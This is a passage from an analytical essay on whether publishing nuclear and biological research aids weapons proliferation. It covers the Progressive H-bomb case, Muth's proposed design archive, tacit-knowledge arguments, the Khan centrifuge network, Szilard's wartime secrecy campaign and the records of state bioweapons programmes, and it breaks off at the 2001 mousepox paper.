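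In *United States v. Progressive*, Warren accepted that Morland had not written a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and talented scientists. But he thought the article might let a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build one sooner. He would rather risk wrongly silencing a magazine than risk helping to cause a nuclear war. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Muth concludes that the case left it unclear how far the government can restrain such speech.

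Nobody has shown publicly that Morland's article helped a country build a hydrogen bomb, but any help would be hard to detect because a government that benefited would have no reason to say so. The Nth Country physicists provide some indirect reassurance. They thought their fission bomb was credible without a test but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one, which suggests that an article alone would not help a country much. The lawsuit itself did harm, because by fighting publicly the government showed readers that the article was worth finding.

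### Muth's archive of tested designs

In 2025, Muth proposed ending secrecy for basic fission weapons, but not for hydrogen bombs. Nuclear powers would put proven designs in a public online archive, written so that an engineering team of ordinary skill could follow them. They would also include plans for manufacturing equipment, storage and maintenance, and warnings about features that had proved unsafe.

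Muth relies on the scarcity of fissile material to keep the archive nearly harmless, but he also thinks secrecy is dangerous. He expects some governments to pursue a bomb whatever the rules are. Without a proven design, they have to develop and test their own, often in hidden underground sites near cities. People living above these sites do not know the risk, emergency services cannot prepare for an accident, and an enemy may bomb them. A tested design would let such a government skip the experiments. Muth compares publishing one to Volvo letting other carmakers use the modern seat belt for free after one of its engineers invented it in 1959.

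The safety argument has some force. Even the United States, with decades of experience, mistakenly loaded six nuclear weapons onto a bomber in 2007 and flew them across the country. A new nuclear state with a poorly designed bomb could have a much worse accident. But an experienced power could give safety advice privately to a state that already has weapons, without publishing a complete design.

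Muth's reform would also leave much of the danger he describes in place. The archive could prevent accidents in weapon experiments, but not in the enrichment plants or reactors that a government would still need to make its material after downloading a weapon design. His examples of danger include a 2020 fire at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium, and the reactors at Yongbyon in North Korea.

The archive might not prevent tests either. Dennis thinks states need to test partly to prove that they are nuclear powers. North Korea's six confirmed tests between 2006 and 2017 showed other governments that it was one, which a borrowed design could not have done. If the archive did persuade a government not to test, other countries would lose a warning. An international network of monitoring stations exists to detect such explosions, and the UN Security Council imposed measures on North Korea after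 its first test in 2006. Muth counts an avoided test as a gain without subtracting the value of that warning.

His comparison with the microwave oven also fits only part of what he would publish. The general idea of a fission bomb is 1940s technology, but the archive would include the parts that let a warhead fit inside a missile. The Nth Country weapon was small enough for an aeroplane or a truck but too big for a missile. A government can threaten a catastrophe with one crude device, but it needs an arsenal it can deliver reliably to threaten one repeatedly and at long range. Published help with making warheads small enough for missiles could matter most to a state that already has plenty of fissile material.

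Finally, Muth attributes part of the scarcity to nature, citing uranium's uneven distribution around the world. But a state can't use uranium ore in a weapon without enriching it or turning some of it into plutonium, so the scarcity depends mostly on industrial plants, export controls and guards.

### Skill as a second bottleneck

A complete design may also be less useful than Muth supposes. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building a bomb.

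The Soviet Union is Mackenzie and Spinardi's most famous example. Its scientists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave them top priority to copy the bomb that Fuchs had described. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, copying it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The delay fits their argument, but it does not show how much was due to a lack of skill and how much to a lack of material. The Soviet Union also had to create a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which could have caused the same delay even if every engineer had understood the documents perfectly.

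Britain had an extra advantage because several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. It too tried to copy that bomb, but it took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a noticeably different design. Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad but needed time to learn how to use it. When it lost the Gulf War in 1991, it still had neither enough fissile material for a bomb nor a working design.

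Livermore is a cleaner comparison because it could draw on an existing American nuclear industry. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. According to Dennis, their first two tests still failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing. But the designers had deliberately tried unfamiliar materials and techniques, so their failures show how hard it is for a new team to improve on a design and are weaker evidence of how hard it is to copy one.

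Pakistan may be the best test of copying. According to press reports, China gave it a bomb design in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis judges that this hardly sped up the Pakistani programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the device. If so, a lack of skill delayed Pakistan even though it had both the design and the material, which is consistent with skill being a second bottleneck. But the transfer was secret, so the press reports may be wrong, and Pakistan may have had political reasons for not moving faster.

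Skill seems to matter even more for advanced weapons. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore told Mackenzie and Spinardi that their enormous computer programs could not replace human judgement. Dennis says it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people with that level of knowledge.

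MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If every country stopped designing them and no younger designers learned from the old ones, the skill would be lost when the old designers died. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original process of invention. They qualified this claim heavily, because textbook physics would survive and people could reinvent the bomb, though with more difficulty than most of us assume. They also found nothing to rule out a crude device put together "reasonably quickly by those prepared to take short cuts", and said that South Africa had to some extent done this.

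Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one element in dismantling a system of materials, institutions and skills, which seems more realistic than expecting disarmament to last through forgetting alone. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, adds that disagreements about what this expertise contains and how much it matters tend to follow people's social interests. This is a reason for some caution about the interviews, since a weapons laboratory seeking money has an incentive to stress how rare its designers' judgement is.

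If skills pass mainly from person to person, training may help a state more than publications do. Carrigan found that successful programmes usually sent some of their scientists to foreign laboratories and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them, J. W. de Villiers, later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. The mass recruitment of unemployed Soviet weapons scientists that Western governments feared after 1991 never happened. Governments worried about journal articles might do better to monitor who trains at laboratories.

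MacKenzie and Spinardi thus treat skill as a second bottleneck, after material. Muth's argument that publication is harmless doesn't depend on this second bottleneck, because he assumes that nobody can build a weapon without the material. But his argument that publication is beneficial assumes that skill is not much of a bottleneck, since the archive is supposed to let an ordinary engineering team produce a reliable weapon without experiments. If tacit knowledge prevents this, governments will keep experimenting and Muth's reform will achieve little. If it doesn't, the archive will also work for anyone else who gets the material, so the better the designs replace experiments, the more the world will depend on keeping every stock of material secure.

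### Terrorists with stolen material

Carrigan recalls that when the Cold War ended, the former Soviet Union had tons of unguarded fissile material, and the United States paid for much of the effort to secure it. Muth argues that no real market for such material exists, even for rich terrorists, but he concedes in a footnote that trafficking does occur, though extremely rarely. As far as the public knows, no terrorist group has ever obtained enough material for a bomb, so what one could do with it has never been directly tested.

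The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment were playing the part of a government, so the experiment does not settle what terrorists could do. Ted Taylor, a former weapons designer, warned about terrorists in *Nuclear Theft* (1974), written with Mason Willrich. In Wellerstein's summary, Taylor argued that terrorists could cause terrible destruction with an explosion too small to interest an army. They would need only one weapon, and it would not have to work predictably or survive years in storage. Much of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe goes into reliability, so lacking it would hinder terrorists less than a government.

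Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier, then researchers at Harvard, defended this view in 2006. They argued that a capable and well-organised group could plausibly build a crude bomb if it had enough fissile material. Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into making the material, they said, so a group that stole it would not need a project on that scale. They concluded that governments should guard the material, because every step after a theft would be easier for the terrorists and harder for governments to stop.

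The political scientist John Mueller argued in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that this was far too pessimistic. He listed about 20 hurdles terrorists would have to clear, from finding trustworthy accomplices to delivering the finished bomb. Even if they had a 50 per cent chance at each one, their chance of clearing all 20 would be about one in a million. With a one-in-three chance at each, it would be about one in 3.5 billion.

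Mueller is right that a plan with many steps can fail in many places, and that people who imagine such plots tend to skip the dull steps. But his result depends heavily on how he divides up the task. Someone who described the same plot as ten hurdles, with the same odds for each, would get about one in a thousand. He also treats every hurdle as equally hard for every group, although a group able to steal the material is probably more capable than most. And his total includes getting the material, whereas Bunn and Wier asked what happens once a group has it.

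Mueller's view that the whole plot is very unlikely to succeed is compatible with Bunn and Wier's view that a group with material would be a serious danger. Selden took a position between them when he looked back on the Nth Country Experiment after the attacks of September 2001. He thought a terrorist group could certainly build a bomb if its members were "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources".

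A published design would matter little if either side is entirely right. If construction is easy for a competent group, as Bunn and Wier suggest, such a group could probably find a crude design without help. If Mueller is right, a design removes one hurdle of 20. At his figure of 50 per cent per hurdle, that would raise the chance of success only from about one in a million to two in a million. Publication would be most dangerous between these extremes, where a group has the material and some competent engineers but no design it trusts. Tested plans would help such a group more than anything Phillips or the Nth Country physicists produced, because those designers could never be sure that their bombs would work.

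Time would matter more to a group that had stolen fissile material than to a state. A government can let its physicists work for three years at a guarded site, but police and intelligence services would be looking for the thieves once the owner noticed the loss. A design the group could trust from the first day would remove much of the delay in which they might be caught.

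## Knowledge that helps a state make the scarce material

Fissile material is scarce because it is hard to make, and making it requires knowledge as well as factories. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes its production as the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. A paper about production could therefore help a government more than a paper about weapon design. Similarly, published methods can reduce the computing power that an AI developer needs.

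The imaginary country from the last section needs six years to make its material, so it has a bomb after seven years with or without a published design. If published research on production cut the six years to four, the country would have a bomb after five. If the research cut the six years to two, design would become the slowest step, at three years. The country would then have a bomb after four years, or after three with a published design. So a design that is harmless when it is published can become useful later if other people publish research on production.

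Muth's plan to control ingredients instead of designs therefore works only if most states can't learn to make the ingredients for themselves.

### Kemp's history of enrichment

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former adviser to the US State Department, thinks most of them now can. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) traces the history of the gas centrifuge, the machine that most countries use to enrich uranium. The abstract refers to twenty countries, while *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp, gives 21 programmes, probably because one country ran two. Kemp's team interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He also drew on once-secret American and British government studies.

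He found that technology was a barrier at first but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. When the United States designed its controls in the 1950s, enrichment required the most advanced engineering tools of the day. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and its requirements have stayed the same, while ordinary industry has moved far beyond them. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could arguably match today.

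Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), says in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states built their enrichment facilities without outside help. This number is slightly different from the previous one, but both can be right because a country with modest resources can still get help from abroad.

Jenkins adds that the necessary information has long been public, so publication probably contributed. It is hard to say how much, because Kemp cites better access to information along with progress in nuclear technology and in the tools that factories use for design and manufacturing. If general industrial progress was the main cause, stricter secrecy about enrichment would have led to only a short delay.

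Kemp thinks the remaining obstacles lie in a state's institutions and motives. A state still has to know how to run a research and development programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed at this for political, bureaucratic and cultural reasons. Most of the countries that learned to enrich uranium, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Kemp concludes that governments should do more to reduce the threats that make states want nuclear weapons, and to make the weapons less prestigious.

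He would keep technical controls because they still make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges and to use other routes to a bomb, and can make a badly run programme worse. CISSM's *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023), from a security research centre at the University of Maryland, similarly concludes that controls denying technology to other countries have slowed determined governments but rarely stopped them, and have encouraged some countries to develop the technology at home.

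I would be more cautious than Kemp about the claim that centrifuges are within reach of nearly all states.

The countries he studied had all started a programme, and countries that try are probably better equipped than those that never do. His finding also applies to governments, not small groups. James Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen plans and parts. A terrorist group would still have to steal or buy its material.

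### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, and took them to Pakistan. He later ran a network that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), argues that Khan's customers lost time rather than gaining it. If he is right, the case is evidence against the view that knowledge about production is very valuable.

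Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In *diffusion*, new users get access to it. In *adoption*, they put it into production or widespread use, but may fail if they lack tacit knowledge, a suitable industry or the ability to absorb it. In *integration*, they rearrange their existing systems around it, which is difficult for a complex or badly governed programme. In *stabilisation*, other governments respond with measures such as arms control and stronger norms to contain or reverse the spread. Publishing a paper achieves diffusion, but the reader still has to adopt and integrate the technology.

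Pakistan had trouble using the centrifuge design that Khan stole from Urenco. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also lacked the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi found so important in weapon design, such as why the designers had made particular choices. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine, and when it switched to Khan's, it had to change the rest of its enrichment plans too. Montgomery cites an estimate from Kemp that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, while simpler, domestically developed programmes took two years on average.

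That comparison gives reason to doubt that plans from an advanced laboratory always save time, but it doesn't prove that the theft delayed Pakistan by four years. The countries with simpler programmes may have had stronger industries, in which case Pakistan would have taken longer than two years without any stolen plans. A simpler machine may also produce less.

Khan's customers had similar problems. He said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained people and technical knowledge they needed. Because his customers all used the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a cargo of parts from the factory to a ship and had the ship intercepted. Knowledge of the machines later helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment plant, including with the Stuxnet computer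 virus.

North Korea had more success with Khan's network. It chose a better design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery accepts that this enlarged North Korea's stockpile, but notes that the country's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not significantly speed up its first bomb.

Montgomery seems too generous in calling the overall result a success for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Acton counts Iran, Pakistan and North Korea among the states whose centrifuges derive from technology stolen from Urenco. Pakistan and North Korea now have nuclear weapons, and Iran went on to enrich enough uranium for several. Montgomery says Khan's customers looked for a shortcut because they lacked confidence in their own industries. A slow programme can still succeed, and without the shortcut some customers might have started much later or not at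 all.

### Where Kemp and Montgomery disagree

Kemp and Montgomery both think that a state's ability to organise research matters more than its access to foreign plans. They disagree about whether other governments can still limit the technology's spread. Kemp expects technical barriers to keep falling, and stresses that a secret centrifuge plant is very hard to detect. Montgomery expects new technologies to make little net difference, because users struggle to adopt them and other governments respond. He applies this even to 3D printing, where a part's digital file is as easy to copy as a paper. The user still needs specialised machines, materials and skill, and an order for unusual materials can warn other governments.

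Montgomery and Kemp draw their evidence from countries that acquired centrifuges in different ways. The Khan network was detectable because its customers bought similar parts from abroad. A country that makes its own parts using public knowledge places fewer suspicious orders. Montgomery's case is therefore reassuring about countries that import their technology, but less so about those that develop their own, which are the ones that worry Kemp.

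Neither case directly tests open publication. Khan passed on secret and faulty plans through private deals. If somebody had published them, experts anywhere could have corrected the mistakes, and a government could have read them without dealing with a supplier whom foreign spies were watching. Inspectors could have read them too. The countries Kemp studied could use public information, but he had no comparable countries without it, so his history can't show how much time it saved.

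North Korea's reactor programme is a closer example of public knowledge helping a state make the scarce material. According to Olli Heinonen's *Nuclear Proliferation Concerns*, North Korea studied reactors using publicly available information about a British design while negotiating to buy a different type from the Soviet Union. By the time those negotiations failed in the mid-1980s, it had begun building a reactor, a fuel factory and a plant to separate plutonium, with little foreign equipment and no known documented outside help. It conducted its first nuclear test about two decades later.

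Public information about production helped North Korea's isolated and determined government towards making the scarce material, which suggests that weapon designs are not the only sensitive knowledge. But nobody knows how long North Korea would have taken without that information, and politics as well as engineering could explain the wait before the test.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The argument about publishing production knowledge predates the atomic bomb. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to think about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off others. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists found the idea of scientific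 secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he was then considering.

Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when he heard that uranium atoms could split. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons, the particles that cause the splitting. He asked the physicist Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, to keep work on this secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

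Szilard nearly succeeded anyway. In March the Columbia physicists found that uranium did release neutrons, and they asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a laboratory in Washington agreed to hold back future results. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had just published the same discovery and refused to withhold its next paper.

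The French team had several reasons for publishing. Joliot believed in open science, and the team feared that losing credit for discoveries would make it harder to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone else would keep quiet, partly because they had seen a news release that wrongly suggested an American team had beaten them to the result.

On 22 April 1939 the French group published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true average is about 2.5. The Columbia group's estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look barely possible, whereas the French overestimate made it look more promising than it was. The French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries then started official research programmes.

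None of those governments had any fissile material in 1939, but the paper persuaded them that it might be worth making. A bottleneck argument would have implied that the paper was harmless, since nobody could have used it to build a weapon.

Szilard tried again in 1940. He held back his own paper on how a reactor might work, and he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which Fermi had made with his student Herbert Anderson. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. The measurement suggested that carbon might work, and carbon, in the form of graphite, was far easier to get than the main alternative, heavy water. Fermi lost his temper at Szilard's request, but he kept the result secret after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually asked him to.

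In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published a discovery that was the first step towards plutonium, without seeing its connection to fission. Other scientists protested, and the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks, physicists had stopped the publication of sensitive American research on fission without any government order. The Berkeley paper shows a weakness in letting authors decide what to publish, since they may not know what their result would mean to someone working on a different problem.

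### Did the missing measurement mislead Germany?

In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made their own measurement of neutron absorption in graphite and got a discouraging result. Germany abandoned graphite for heavy water, which it never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That figure is therefore the best candidate for a fact whose secrecy misdirected an industrial effort.

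Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist in the German project, later blamed Bothe's experiment. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account. They find that Bothe measured his graphite fairly well, and that the American and German teams both used the same incorrect value for another property of carbon. Fermi's 1940 figure was close to the modern one for pure carbon, but almost certainly by accident, through errors in an experiment on impure graphite. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got a less favourable result.

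Bothe's graphite was unsuitable because it contained too much of an impurity that absorbs neutrons. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the impurity within months. The German army knew about it when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but judged that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. Germany had stopped receiving the American raw material for its best graphite in January 1940, and its steel industry badly needed the inferior substitutes. The army also wanted projects that would help soon. Park and colleagues conclude that giving up on graphite was reasonable and that shortages explain the decision better than ignorance does.

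The Americans had a similar problem but more resources. In early 1941 a manufacturer told Szilard that removing the impurity would take more research than it wanted to do. A graphite company in Pennsylvania then turned out to be using an unusually pure raw material from a nearby oil company. The government gave the work the highest wartime priority and took over a large manufacturer's production capacity. Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942.

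Park and colleagues make a strong case about the 1942 decision, but it doesn't quite settle what publication in 1940 would have done. Fermi's figure matched Heisenberg's theoretical prediction from 1939. If the Germans had seen Fermi's figure before Bothe's experiment, they would have had good reason to suspect his graphite and look for purer graphite while the army was still interested. Hanle's explanation came later, and Bothe apparently never learned of it directly. Even so, Germany had nothing like the Pennsylvanian material, and the technique that could have cleaned its graphite was not invented until 1947. Secrecy probably denied Germany a useful hint, but Germany would have struggled to act on it.

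The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, reaches a similarly modest conclusion in *New report* (2015). It judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events might have gone. The effect elsewhere is less clear. Weart says that Soviet and British scientists also neglected carbon, which German shortages can't explain. If he is right, the secret may have delayed both a future rival of the United States and an ally.

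### Laser enrichment

Szilard had to guess what effect a result would have before anyone could know. The American government faced a similar problem when a company proposed to enrich uranium commercially with lasers, but it had years to consider it.

By 1999, the United States had abandoned its own laser enrichment programme after 27 years and more than $2 billion, which gave other governments reason to think the technology a waste of money. In 2006, General Electric bought the rights to a laser process from Silex Systems, an Australian company, and in 2009 its joint venture with Hitachi applied for a licence to build a commercial plant. The details of the process were classified, so the company was not proposing to publish them. But a profitable plant would have shown the world that laser enrichment was worth pursuing, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense.

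Acton lists what an assessment would have had to consider. Commercial success might inspire other states to develop the process themselves, and foreign governments might steal its secrets. The company had boasted that its plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant, which suggested that a secret plant of this kind would be harder to find. It was also unclear whether technical barriers would prevent the process from making weapon-grade uranium, and how well international inspections would work. Acton does not think the answer was obvious, because some of the evidence was secret and the rest required difficult political judgements.

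Nobody in the government tried to weigh all this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues the licences, said its only role in preventing proliferation was to check how the company protected classified information. It left everything else to the executive branch, which ignored the issue. Among those with detailed knowledge of the process, only the company attempted an assessment, and it stood to profit. Its unpublished report was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. The commission granted the licence in September 2012, but more than three years later the company still had not decided whether to build the plant.

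Acton describes three strategies that governments have used for new nuclear technology: develop it and refuse to share it, develop it and sell it under conditions such as inspections, or refrain from developing it and encourage others to do the same. Since 1976, the United States has mostly followed the third strategy for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Doing the same for laser enrichment would have cost electricity customers little, since enrichment typically accounts for no more than 5 per cent of the price of nuclear power. But Silex Systems might then have tried to take its process to another country, and Acton leaves open whether the United States could have prevented that.

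## Biological weapons programmes and disputed papers

A biological weapon needs no scarce material like plutonium, and hospitals and drug companies already use most of the equipment needed to make one. Yet relatively few governments and terrorist groups have built biological weapons, which suggests that either few wanted to or something other than access to material stopped them.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that the main obstacle is acquiring skill and the kind of organisation in which people can develop and share it. Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, expanded the article into a book of the same name in 2014. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former Soviet and American programmes. In an interview on the podcast *Hear This Idea*, she explains that biological programmes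 mostly don't struggle to get material, but that living organisms make the learning harder because they react to small changes in their surroundings and experience with one is little help with another.

People draw opposite conclusions about publication from this. If knowledge is the main barrier, scientific papers look more dangerous in biology than in nuclear physics. But Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the missing knowledge is mostly tacit, so papers can't supply it. In her book she opposes restrictions on publishing, saying they make it harder for health officials to prepare for outbreaks and lead other countries to suspect the United States of keeping results for military use.

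### What the weapons programmes spent and achieved

The book compares five programmes. The sums come from different decades, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Programme | Time and money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years and $35 billion | Bombs filled with several well-known pathogens, but no weapon based on an engineered one |
| United States | 27 years and about $700 million | A small arsenal using about half a dozen pathogens and toxins |
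| Iraq | 20 years, with more than $80 million spent in the last five | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years and more than $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years and about $10 million | No working biological weapon |

The Soviet programme made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, according to a defector cited in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a published debate about the book. But by the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the American programme, despite starting 20 years earlier. It spent its last two decades trying mainly to engineer new pathogens for weapons. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, this work never got past the exploratory stage.

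In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence that documents are not enough is the case of an anthrax weapon designed in Russia. Soviet officials sent the complete instructions, with samples, to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. By her account, the factory's staff could not make the weapon until some of its designers came to work beside them, and even then they needed three more years to adapt the process to the new site. The whole effort took five years, and the result differed from the original.

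Stepnogorsk's staff had the full instructions, the organism and the backing of a superpower, which is more help than any journal article would give a reader. The case therefore strongly supports her claim that documents don't replace experience, at least for making a weapon in quantity. It is weaker evidence that the documents were of little use, because nobody knows how long the factory would have taken without them.

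Talented scientists also needed years to learn weapons work. When the Soviet government set up Vector, a virus laboratory, in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from the nearby university in Novosibirsk. They spent their first five years being trained by experienced weapons scientists from another laboratory. Veterans of the American programme told Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades to feel they understood their pathogens well enough.

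She also found that experts forget how much they know. Several former weapons scientists first told her that terrorists could easily make a biological weapon. When she asked them to go through the work stage by stage, they kept thinking of things the terrorists would have to know, and eventually agreed that it was not so simple. Her question invited them to look for difficulties, and almost any job sounds harder when described stage by stage. But their first answers suggest that an expert's judgement that a task is easy may be a poor guide to what a beginner can do.

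The same problem occurs in ordinary research. A young Belgian scientist spent about a year at a New York laboratory learning a single poliovirus research technique that universities teach openly. He mastered it there but could not repeat it when he went home.

In another of her examples, Western physicists long disbelieved certain Soviet measurements of sapphire crystals, until a visiting Russian obtained the same results in a British laboratory. His hosts then kept trying for about a year until they matched him. Knowing that a result is possible makes people persist, which is Bostrom's idea hazard on a small scale. In this case, though, it took a personal demonstration to convince people after the written results had failed to.

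### Why organisation mattered

Ouagrham-Gormley blames organisation as much as missing skill. People learn laboratory work by talking to colleagues and watching them, and a secret programme has to limit both. Soviet officials kept laboratories apart so that no one would know too much. In the Soviet, Iraqi and Aum programmes, people who feared punishment for failure reported false results. Leaders of secret programmes also tend to value loyalty over competence. Iraq replaced capable scientists with people it trusted politically, and at one point a dentist ran one of South Africa's facilities.

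The American programme did better in these respects, but it lacked strong political support, about a dozen agencies shared the decisions, and its projects kept stopping and starting.

Aum Shinrikyo combined many of these weaknesses. The people in its biological programme had almost no relevant training, and the cult lost some of the skill it had built up when it moved the work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid attention. Its ample money and equipment did not make up for this. Before the police raids of 1995, it was richer and faced less interference than most terrorist groups, and Ouagrham-Gormley says it operated more like a state. A poorer group on the run would presumably do worse. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, wondered whether American talk of how easy biological weapons were to make was a trick to waste terrorists' time.

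### How much the failures prove

The programmes did not all fail. In the roundtable, the political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that the book never clearly defined success. Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she meant a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and that by this standard the United States and the Soviet Union both succeeded, although their armed forces were dissatisfied with the results. The three smaller programmes did not meet the standard. South Africa's may not belong in the comparison, because it was meant to supply poisons to assassins and, as Hymans points out, it did so.

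The record suggests, then, that a rich state can acquire the necessary skill with enough money and time. Lack of skill looks more like a real barrier for small groups, but Aum is the book's only example of one. Even if each of the three smaller programmes had started with a one-in-four chance of success, there would have been about a 42 per cent chance that all three failed.

Hymans's most worrying objection is that armies want a weapon not only to kill but also to hit a chosen target, act predictably and spare their own troops. Someone who only wants to kill many people doesn't need those other qualities. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. According to Hymans, it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Yet the Soviet Union did not begin large-scale tests of its anthrax weapon until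 the late 1980s.

Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the Sverdlovsk accident involved an unfinished product, not a weapon. That is a fair use of her definition, but the unfinished product was still dangerous to the city. The accident shows that a state can become very dangerous before it has a weapon that satisfies its military. It provides little evidence about what a small group could do, because the anthrax came from a superpower's military plant, which no terrorist group has.

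The argument from past failures is weakest for contagious diseases. Iraq and Aum both worked on anthrax and botulinum toxin, neither of which normally spreads from person to person, so killing large numbers would have required large quantities and a means of spreading them. A contagious virus multiplies in the people it infects. Most states would see contagion as a defect, since the disease could spread to their own population. A group that did not care about this would need neither mass production nor a bomb, so the difficulties that defeated many programmes at those stages would not stop it.

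Lewis and colleagues make a similar distinction between worst cases. They think a newly discovered form of botulinum toxin could become a weapon of terror, whereas a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus would threaten civilisation.

Ouagrham-Gormley criticises other analysts for looking only at how someone might obtain a pathogen, because a pathogen "is not a weapon" until people have produced it in quantity and found a way to deliver it. That criticism is persuasive for anthrax but much less so for a contagious disease. Her evidence about skill still applies to obtaining or making a virus and handling it competently. The Vector recruits needed years of training although they were already virologists. But an attacker using a contagious virus would need fewer kinds of skill, some of which medical researchers have.

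All five programmes also began in the twentieth century. Montgomery, whose study of the Khan network was discussed in the last section, also took part in the roundtable. He thought the Soviet programme was a poor test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons, because it was so badly run that its failure might reflect management more than biology. The sociologist Lynn Eden noted that a much easier way to edit genes appeared in 2012, as Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing the book, and asked whether her conclusions would still hold.

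Ouagrham-Gormley answers that every new tool creates new problems, which only people with experience can recognise and fix. Researchers have since begun to test this directly in trials with AI models. Her historical cases can't settle the question, and she seems to accept this elsewhere in the roundtable. Montgomery suggested leaving hostile groups to waste their effort on weapons that would never work. Ouagrham-Gormley rejected the idea, partly because "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

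The podcast's host raised a related worry that the next group might be better managed. She replied that secrecy pushes a group to choose loyal people over able ones. This is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. It also makes part of the barrier legal, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons and so forces programmes to hide. If governments stopped fearing the consequences of being caught, they could organise the work more openly, and past failures would be a weaker guide to what they could do.

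### Mousepox, 2001

The best-known disputes about publication began when civilian scientists, nearly all of them working on disease or pests, obtained results that someone else might misuse. These disputes did not involve weapons programmes.

In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that had unexpectedly killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is not a human disease, but it is related to smallpox, and readers worried that a similar change could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine.

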